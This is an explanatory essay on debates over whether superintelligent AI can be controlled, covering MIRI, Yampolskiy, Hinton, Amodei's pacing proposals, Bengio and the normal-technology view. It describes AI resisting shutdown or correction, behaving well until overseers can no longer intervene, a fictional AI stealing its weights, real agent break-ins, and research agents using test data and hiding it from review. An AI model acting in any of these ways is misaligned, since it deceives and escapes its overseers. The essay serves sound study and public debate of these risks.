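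To make a model helpful, developers have people rate its answers and then adjust its weights to make highly rated answers more likely. MIRI objects that this rewards behaviour, and many different goals could lead to the same good behaviour during training. Its main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured organisms that left more descendants, but people ended up craving sweet and fatty food. Those cravings led people to nutritious food before junk food existed. Similarly, a model that learns to be helpful may be pursuing something that only coincided with helpfulness in training. The difference might show only when the system became more capable or met a new situation.

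This problem is different from Wiener's. His war machine had exactly the goal its builders gave it, but they chose a bad goal. MIRI thinks developers are far from being able to reliably give a system any particular goal.

Critics say evolution is the wrong comparison. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, point out that natural selection can change only genes, which don't store what a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts every weight in the network directly. They think training is more like an upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. The three have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they note that critics say their work will destroy the world. Kraus, who has no such stake, adds that no engineer could pause evolution to run tests and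 make changes.

Another objection is that models should turn out fairly similar to people because they learn mostly from human writing, however many stranger minds are possible. The researcher Quintin Pope argues this in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, on their book's website, that a model can predict the words of kind people without being kind. They give the example of an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say. She doesn't become drunk herself, and her predictions would get worse if she did.

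The example of the actress is a good reason not to judge a model's goals by its manner. But the actress has no hidden plan to do harm, so the example supports uncertainty about a model's goals, not a prediction that they will be dangerous. MIRI predicts catastrophe despite this uncertainty because it argues that most possible goals would be disastrous if a superintelligence pursued them. That prediction follows if the goals that training produces are more or less random, which the critics deny.

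Barnett and colleagues also complain that no test could disprove the theory, because its supporters can explain away any friendly behaviour by an AI as a performance. By that reasoning, they write, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone. They say known cases of AI misbehaviour, such as blackmail in tests, are "distinctly human, not alien", but a reader commented under the essay that any human who became superintelligent would also be quite likely to cause a disaster.

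### Instrumental convergence

A capable system may need power to reach almost any goal, just as Hinton's traveller needs a taxi to reach the airport. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the best-known version of the general theory, called instrumental convergence. It holds that agents with very different final goals will adopt the same intermediate goals, because these help achieve nearly any final goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives Bostrom's list of intermediate goals: self-preservation, keeping one's current goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

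An AI system could resist being shut down or given a new goal without having emotions or an instinct for survival. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that protects its queen because losing it makes winning less likely. Shutdown is an obstacle to nearly every goal, because a system that is switched off can't work towards its goal. A change of goal is also an obstacle, because the system would stop working towards the old one.

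A simplified calculation shows why agents with many different goals may have a reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome and staying switched on leaves nine others within reach. If the agent's favourite outcome is equally likely to be any of the ten, it has a reason to avoid shutdown in nine cases out of ten. With 99 other outcomes, that rises to 99 cases out of 100. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general theorems, which show that agents tend to keep their options open.

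Like MIRI's argument about training, the calculation assumes that goals are random. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that even random desires would bias an agent towards such choices but not guarantee them. *The Veto Variable* tries to avoid the assumption by arguing that a possible human veto is a disadvantage to an agent with any goal it must persist to achieve. But it concedes that this establishes an incentive without showing how strong it is, and so doesn't predict what the agent will do. An agent could have some reason to avoid shutdown and a stronger reason to accept it, for instance if training had made it value following instructions.

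*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also points out that seeking some power falls far short of seeking enough to overthrow humanity. A delivery robot that keeps its battery charged and avoids dead ends preserves its options without threatening anyone. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that the argument requires substantial extra assumptions to show that shutting AI down would be catastrophically difficult.

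MIRI answers that companies are deliberately building the dangerous kind of agent. A system is useful for a task lasting months only if it gets around obstacles, and people who want to interrupt it are one such obstacle. This argument is persuasive for open-ended tasks but less so for a system that translates a document and then stops.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the theory but thinks it may predict little, because we can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. A laboratory, for example, is more useful than an army to an agent looking for a cure. He finds, however, that the theory predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. A weak agent that tries to seize control risks a lot and will probably fail, whereas a superintelligence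 might expect to succeed. The theory is therefore most useful for the systems that worry MIRI, and good behaviour by weaker systems is only limited evidence against it.

### Outwitting the overseers

MIRI quotes Stuart Russell's comparison of the world to a larger chessboard. People can't predict which moves a chess program will use to beat a human player, but they can predict that it will win. MIRI pictures a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people and never rest. In one week they would do about 190 years of thinking. MIRI accepts that experiments would be slower than thinking, but expects such a nation to need fewer of them.

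Tests are also less informative when a system can predict its overseers. If it pursued the wrong goal and expected engineers to correct it, its best plan would be to behave well until they no longer could. Until then, its test results would be the same as a harmless system's.

Even people who expect to control superintelligence often accept that an unaligned one could outmanoeuvre its operators. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, finds this view among experts who expect whoever builds superintelligence first to dominate the world. Unlike the pessimists, these experts expect someone to find a reliable method of control in time.

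Kraus objects that intelligence isn't the same as power. The book tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI that steals its own weights, gets access to laboratories and starts a pandemic. People could have stopped Sable at every obstacle it overcomes, with better computer security, stricter laboratories or other AI models that read its messages. The story also assumes that the rest of the world hardly reacts. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet nobody suspects that an AI is behind its cyberattacks. In summer 2026, by contrast, AI companies disclosed break-ins by their own models.

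Institutions often let weaker parties constrain stronger ones. Barnett and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which would be hard to switch off but can't take over the world. No single customer or employee can match its resources, but courts can fine it, regulators can block its acquisitions, and its staff can leave. Some economists' arguments also support this view, such as Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which says that someone who is better at everything can still gain by trading with a weaker partner.

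MIRI replies that trade lasts only while the stronger party gains more from it than from conquest. People didn't keep trading with horses after they invented cars. The Microsoft example has a similar limit, because the company consists of people and depends on customers, banks and electricity suppliers who obey the law. A superintelligence that could run its own factories and power stations wouldn't depend on any of them. Institutions could plausibly restrain AI while it needs people, but that is no reason to expect them to restrain it afterwards.

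Kraus suggests that billions of other AI agents might still oppose a rogue one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such agents to bargain with one another and leave people out, since nobody would have known how to make any of them care about humanity. This reply depends on the first step of the argument, because if developers can align most agents fairly well, those agents have much less reason to side with the rogue.

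### The one-attempt argument

Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers will not be able to make superintelligence safe the way they made cars and aircraft safer, by studying crashes and changing the designs. They argue in *A Closer Look at Before and After* that engineers can test their methods safely only before AI is able to kill everyone, but the methods have to work afterwards. They compare this to making a colleague the dictator of a country. His supporters could first try him out as mock dictator of a town, but he would know that the townspeople could still beat him up, so his good behaviour there would reveal little about what he would do once he had an army.

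In a later essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky takes examples from space travel. In 1982 NASA sent a software update to Viking 1, a lander on Mars, to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. NASA had planned for mistakes, but this one left the lander unable to receive a correction. A flaw in an AI system's shutdown mechanism could be just as hard to repair. NASA also lost contact with another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was an explosion of fuel vapour that had leaked and built up during eleven months without gravity. Tests on Earth could not have reproduced those conditions.

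Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp break between the time before AI can defeat humanity and the time after. They argue that if AI grows more powerful gradually, there will be a long period in which systems can sometimes resist control but can't defeat humanity. People will notice the failures and correct them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5, when its models became much better at following instructions. The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a similar point in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. He adds that the book describes accidents with reactors and spacecraft but never mentions the reactors and spacecraft that worked. Even Viking 1 had run on Mars for six years before the update disabled it.

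Yudkowsky answers that gradual change doesn't guarantee enough time to learn. In 1929 France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts against a German invasion. In 1940 the German army came through the forested Ardennes, where the French had expected any advance to be slow. The invasion was gradual in that one battalion followed another, but France fell before it could use what it was learning.

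One reader commented on the essay that both sides agree there will be a first time when failure could be fatal, and that people can learn something from weaker systems beforehand, but disagree about how much of what they learn will still apply. That seems right, and neither side's examples can settle the question. Space probes fail for reasons that have little to do with AI, while every improvement up to GPT-5 came from working on models that had no chance of taking over.

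### How sure MIRI is

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI.

Figures this high require near-certainty at every step. Suppose that extinction happens only if a superintelligence has the wrong goals, those goals lead it to seek power over people, it can defeat them, and nobody can correct the mistake in time. To reach 90% overall, the four probabilities have to average about 97.4%, each judged on the assumption that the earlier steps hold (0.974⁴ ≈ 0.90). None of the steps has evidence strong enough to justify a probability that high. Someone who thinks each step is 80% likely gets 41%, and someone who thinks each is 62% likely gets about 15%, the middle of Hinton's range. Two people can therefore agree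 that every step is more likely than not and still reach very different estimates of the risk of extinction.

The case for stopping doesn't depend on a figure that high. Kraus calls such confidence premature, but also says that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. MIRI wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. It also wants governments to track the necessary computer hardware and prepare an "off switch" for AI development, so that they could enforce a ban quickly. It thinks finding a method of alignment could take several generations of researchers, a much longer delay than in most proposals to slow development for safety work.

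### Yampolskiy's impossibility claim

MIRI believes that there are ways, in principle, to build a superintelligence with the right goals. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that the control problem has no solution. By control he means that humanity remains safely in charge while benefiting from a superior intelligence. His case, which he has also made in interviews and talks, rests on five premises:

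1. Nobody has shown that control is possible, and computer scientists should check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it.
2. The case that counts is the hardest one, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself.
3. To control such a system, people would have to explain, predict and verify what it does and give it unambiguous instructions.
4. A system that rewrites itself, and that can store parts of its code elsewhere, never stays verified.
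5. A single failure could end humanity, so any safety below 100% is insufficient.

The third premise comes from slides that Yampolskiy (2023) prepared for Kentucky's legislature. The fourth comes from a podcast interview with him, which *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down into separate claims. There he compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because such control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more.

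The first premise can't prove impossibility, since a problem that nobody has solved may still have a solution. Yampolskiy writes that the status of the control problem isn't known "with any degree of confidence". The comparison with perpetual motion is also too strong, because perpetual motion machines would break well-tested laws of nature, and no comparable law forbids controlling something more intelligent than oneself.

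A more serious argument rests on Rice's theorem, a mathematical result from 1953. It implies that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) applies this to an AI agent that issues refunds. No procedure can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will stay within its refund limit. But the theorem only rules out a procedure that works for every program. A shop can have its payment system reject any refund above the limit, whatever the agent does. It can also use only agents simple enough to check, and Yampolskiy himself says that engineers can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses. Nobody knows whether measures like these could contain a superintelligence, but Rice's theorem doesn't show that they would fail.

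*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The paper notes that an AI could therefore be safe even if nobody could prove it within the system. The theorem limits what people can prove but doesn't settle whether they can keep control of AI.

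Yampolskiy's argument still shows that control can't be guaranteed. If the chance of a fatal failure is 1% every year, the chance of at least one within a century is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and over a long enough time it approaches certainty. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year as methods improve, the total never exceeds 2%. Yampolskiy's premises rule out a total risk of zero, but they don't show which of these two futures is more likely.

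He would reply that 2% is too much, because where extinction is possible "there is no such thing as partial safety". This is a judgement about acceptable risk, not a proof that control is impossible. It also obscures how much better a 2% chance of extinction would be than a 63% chance. An opinion essay in Scientific American nevertheless treated his paper as settling that the control problem has no solution. His university's UofL News more carefully described his later book as explaining why he thinks control is unlikely. He wants AI development slowed or suspended until researchers can assure its safety, though by his own argument they could never do so for superintelligence.

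### Hinton and AI that cares about people

Like MIRI, Hinton expects AI to seek power. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that a smart AI system would quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. His proposal, reported by Rogelberg (2025) in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, was that developers should give AI something like "maternal instincts" instead of trying to dominate it. Hinton said the only case he knew of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother.

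He also expected most caring systems to keep these instincts, because they wouldn't want people to die. If a capable system protects whatever goals it has, it will protect good ones too, so instrumental convergence would help humanity in this case.

By spring 2026 Hinton was complaining that hardly anyone was working on making AI that cares about people. He told an audience in New York that competition between bands of chimps had left humans loyal to their own group and nasty to others, and that competition between companies was unlikely to produce AI that is kind to people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports that Hinton wanted developers to try many different approaches, including choosing training material more carefully, just as parents wouldn't teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers.

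In August 2026, after the disclosures of break-ins by AI models, Hinton said people wouldn't be able to keep control simply by outthinking AI. According to Egan's *Godfather of AI*, he still thought developers might be able to make AI care about people more than about itself, "because we're still in control".

The comparison with a baby gives only limited support to the idea that people could control a smarter AI. A mother responds when her baby cries, but she decides where it sleeps and what it eats, and the baby can't correct her mistakes. Hinton is therefore proposing a kind of alignment, which may or may not make control unnecessary. He also hasn't said how to achieve it. If MIRI is right that developers can't choose a system's goals, they can't choose to make it care for people as a mother would. Yudkowsky and Soares considered training an AI only on humanity's kind words, and predicted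 that it would express kindness movingly without being kind.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, rejects Hinton's description of AI systems as "beings". He argues that researchers are creating interactive fiction that predicts the language of real beings, and that sounding human is not evidence of experiencing anything. His objection is fair, but it matters less to the argument about control, because an AI system can beat people without experiencing anything, as chess programs do.

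Hinton usually puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10% to 20%, but reports differ on the period. Lichtenberg gives 30 years, while Egan gives no time limit. MIRI quotes Hinton as once saying 10% within 20 years, and as saying "more than 50%" in April 2024. The figure is best read as a rough measure of how worried he is, since he said in August 2026 that nobody really has a clue what AI will be like in ten years.

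### Why some holders of this view treat misuse as secondary

MIRI believes it makes almost no difference who builds a superintelligence, because a private company, an army, a democracy and a dictatorship would all lose control of it, and everyone would die. Keeping the technology away from terrorists or hostile governments would not help if even the most careful builder would fail. For the same reason, MIRI rejects the argument that responsible countries should hurry to build it before irresponsible ones do.

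This argument applies only to superintelligence. People can misuse weaker systems without losing control of them. MIRI notes that its proposed off switch would also help with smaller emergencies, such as a flood of misinformation from bots during an epidemic. Yampolskiy notes that the usual worst case, extinction caused by a flawed system, leaves out a superintelligence deliberately designed to be malevolent. Hinton treats misuse as a main concern and expects many "nasty cyberattacks", because defenders have to succeed every time and attackers only once.

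Experts who think operators will keep control of advanced AI tend to worry about what those operators will do with it. Amadori and colleagues describe a belief that the first country to build a superintelligence could easily disable its rivals' defences and rule unchallenged. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that, whether or not any system escapes control, the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence will give people, including easier ways to create dangerous technologies. He thinks many people have wrongly dismissed the risk of extinction because they find a rogue AI implausible. He also warns that much alignment work, however well meant, brings dangerous capabilities closer. If he is right, solving the problem that worries MIRI most could make misuse more dangerous.

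## The case that control can be achieved if there is enough time

Many people who build AI agree that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, but they expect researchers to work it out given enough time. They worry that AI capabilities are advancing faster than safety research. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Others who share this worry think the work will take many years and want development to pause.

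### Why Amodei wants to slow down

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei criticised people who had called for "extreme actions" against AI in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify them. By September he wanted the whole industry to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

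His other reason was the July break-in by a swarm of OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, if it were just as misaligned, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He based the misalignment in this warning on a real incident, but the timing is a forecast that nobody can fully check before September 2027.

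Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or attack computers. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can now study the misbehavior directly.

Some of the industry's employees had made a more cautious request before Amodei did. In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026, 1,134 people, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, asked the US government for tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

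Amodei's proposals rest on his belief that the risk depends on developers' choices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and he thinks the risks can become "very small" with the right choices.

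Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that careful work solves most of the problems of today's systems, but he has doubts about superintelligence. MIRI would agree that the risk depends on people's choices, but thinks the only choice that makes it small is not to build superintelligence yet.

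### Assessments, outside testers and waiting periods

Amodei's November essay outlines a possible US law. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents publicly. Government agencies, or testers they license, would also examine the models. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.

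The most novel part of Amodei's proposal is a limit on how quickly AI can improve itself. AI models already do routine jobs for their developers, such as writing code that filters training data. A future model might build its successor without humans taking part or understanding the process, and the successor might do the same. Amodei thinks this could become possible soon and that no company should do it. He would therefore bar companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve later models for the first 60 to 90 days, and let a government agency lengthen the wait. He compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

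Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. The delay allowed Anthropic to move staff to security work, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei promised to extend the delay if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

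He still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". He fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he doesn't want to give up AI's benefits. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He also believes developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

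Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the assessments, the outside testing and the embedded evaluators. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) he says making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, has also called for a pause. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

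So the dispute over a pause is partly about how hard the research is. If alignment needs another year, a country with a year's lead could wait, but no country can provide ten years alone.

### What researchers still have to solve

The Singapore Consensus, the list of research priorities mentioned earlier, is the broadest statement of the unfinished work. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. They divided the problems into four areas.

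| Area | Purpose | Example of an unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | To learn what a system might do before relying on it | Tests that still work when a model recognises them and hides its abilities |
| Development | To build systems that do what their designers specified | Removing dangerous knowledge from an open-weight model so that nobody can train it back in |
| Control | To monitor running systems and intervene | Verifying the work of AI systems that supervise other AI systems |
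| Societal resilience | To limit the damage when prevention fails | Detecting harmful campaigns by groups of agents working together |

The contributors also want researchers to define "red lines", meaning abilities or behaviour that would signal a danger of losing control. The lack of such definitions is a problem for Amodei's plan, because a regulator with the power to block a model needs to know where the lines are. Lifland expects disputed judgement calls for the same reason, but still prefers a fallible regulator to companies judging their own products.

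The contributors believe that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. This view supports Amodei's emphasis on choices. The contributors don't claim that every problem on the list has a solution, or estimate how long the work would take.

### Bengio's predictors without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, wants to avoid building superhuman agents until researchers know how to make them safe. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without trying to cause them. He founded a nonprofit, LawZero, that year to develop it.

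The design has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other answers questions by weighting those theories by how well the evidence supports them. Suppose someone asks whether a new drug will damage patients' livers. A theory with 80% of the weight puts the chance at 2%, and a rival theory with 20% of the weight puts it at 50%. The system would answer 11.6% (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.5). A system that used only the first theory would answer 2% and greatly understate the risk.

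Bengio's design, a pure predictor, is meant to remove the cause of power-seeking. Unlike the agents that worry MIRI, it has no goal in the outside world, so it gains nothing from staying switched on or from persuading people to act on its answers. It could also guard ordinary agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm. A separate program would block the action if that probability was too high.

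The obvious weakness is that people can easily turn a good predictor into an agent. They need only ask which action is most likely to make them rich, take that action, and ask again. Companies have strong reasons to do this, because customers pay for work as well as advice. Using the predictor as a guard answers this objection only if its estimates stay accurate when a very capable agent proposes something nobody has seen before. MIRI's doubt about training applies here too, since developers who can't choose a system's goals may also be unable to ensure that it has none. The design also does much less to prevent misuse than to prevent loss of control, because a poisoner could ask an honest predictor which poison works best.

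### AI systems as safety researchers

AI might also make up for some of the missing time by doing safety research itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five AI agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, ten known failures to reduce in small open-weight models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and power-seeking. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, and used the score to choose its next attempt. Each team worked for up to 48 hours.

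A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If a model passed 40% of a test before training and 70% afterwards, the method scored 50%, because it had closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined several tests for each failure so that a method got zero overall if even one of them showed no improvement.

The agents reduced all ten failures. Their leading methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers, given up to eight hours each, devised methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

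The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 that were scored, some of which will have scored well by luck. But the agents would still be useful if they were only nearly as good as people, because they are cheap and work day and night.

The more serious limitation is that the experiment needed failures that researchers can already measure. Chen and colleagues chose such failures partly because automating the work on them is comparatively safe. On a problem where people have to judge the answer themselves, a mistaken or dishonest AI researcher could mislead them. Even on these measurable failures, monitoring found cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). Some agents used test data and hid the fact so that their method would pass review. The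 reviewer that approved each method's code was also Claude Opus 4.8, so the experiment relied on the kind of AI supervision that the Singapore Consensus says people don't yet know how to verify.

The experiment also didn't test whether AI can judge which problems are worth working on. Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures and the tests for them, and told each agent which failure to reduce. The agents chose their own methods, and starting them from a human researcher's idea didn't improve their results. Automated researchers may therefore need little guidance on how to fix a problem once somebody has defined it and found a way to score it.

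A slowdown meant to last until models are safe enough also needs good tests, because somebody has to recognise when they are. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each new threshold of capability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and suggest tracking progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the plan as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if an outsider decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. But perplexity measures capability, and there is no comparable measure of whether a model would accept correction once it could refuse.

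### How much time the delays would buy

Forecasters have estimated how long Amodei's measures would delay dangerous AI. All the estimates below come from the AI Futures Project or people using its model, so they aren't independent.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Milestone delayed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run postponed by six weeks | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
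| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| Limit of 15% on the computing used for capability research | About a year | Rapid self-improvement | Larsen and Dean |

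Postponing a training run does little to delay superintelligence because the research behind it continues. Waiting periods are more effective because the delays add up over successive models. But Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. By their figures, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.1 days. At that rate, a company would have to hold back each model for nearly six months to gain one year, the minimum Amodei hopes for.

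In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose instead to limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, and to shift the freed computing power to serving customers and safety research. They think this would gain about a year, but that a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to set up something more lasting.

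The harshest reaction, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), supposes that the point of no return is six generations of Claude away, in which case six 14-day waits would add 84 days. Häggström compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop.

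In Amodei's defence, these figures measure only when dangerous AI arrives, but the amount of safety work done by then also matters. The 18,000 repairs at Anthropic were worth making even if the training delay moved that date by only three days. Lifland also sees some value in practising a waiting period before a longer one is needed. Even so, Anthropic has offered only weeks, far less than the year or two that Amodei says would make a large difference.

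### Whether rivals would follow

Amodei relies partly on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices spread to others. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do this. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that competitors copy the race for capability as well as the safety practices, which does more harm than good if Anthropic's standards are too low.

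*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies publicly endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September. Later that month, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Anthropic's own wait is also much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone. Häggström considers this indefensible, because a company that believes it may destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do. Amodei answers that only a law can make every company comply.

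A US law wouldn't bind China. Amodei wants the US to keep restricting exports of advanced chips while seeking cooperation on safety, and he thinks it is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Its lead may well be long enough for a 90-day wait, but it is much less likely to be long enough for the many years that Lifland thinks necessary.

### Whether the call serves the companies that make it

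David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that large companies can afford the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. In September, he said that the companies were free to slow down on their own, and that product liability, rather than a system of official approval, should keep them in check (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

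Amodei does have something to gain. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would suit a company in the lead. Dave Karpf, a scholar of technology and politics, made a similar point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. But his conclusion was the opposite of Sacks's. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argued that the industry can't restrain itself, and that embedded evaluators will achieve little without heavy penalties like those that make banks listen to their supervisors.

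Sacks's objection about small businesses would be strong against a law that covered every model, but Amodei's waiting period applies only to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. If Congress kept to that definition, a firm adapting a small model for its own use would be unaffected. A newcomer building a frontier model would face the costs, but it would already be spending enormous sums on computing.

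Amodei supports liability too, but doesn't think it is enough. Courts award damages after the harm, and a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, which he would be unlikely to want if he were seeking the protection of a single set of rules.

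## The case that AI will remain a controllable tool

Some experts expect AI to remain a tool that people can control, mostly by methods engineers already know. They worry more about the people and organisations that use it, and they think the argument about pauses and waiting periods starts from a mistaken assumption.

The best-known defenders of this view disagree about how capable AI will become. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over several decades. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks today's language models are a limited technology. Andrew Ng, a former head of the research group Google Brain, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford researcher whose ImageNet database helped start the AI boom of the 2010s, object mainly to how people describe the danger.

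### Why capability need not bring power

The most developed version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025 and are expanding into a book. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they admitted that the title would ideally have been "AI as Technology".

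Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to change the world. In the usual account of loss of control, AI gains power as it becomes more capable, and escapes control once it has enough power. People who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can stop capable systems from gaining power, so they look for ways to make powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop capable systems from gaining that power. For example, an AI system may be better at finance than anyone at a bank, but it can't move the bank's money unless somebody gives it access to the accounts.

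Hacking complicates this argument because an AI system that hacks well can gain access that nobody gave it. After the break-ins of summer 2026, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) called cyberattacks an urgent risk because agents can carry them out autonomously.

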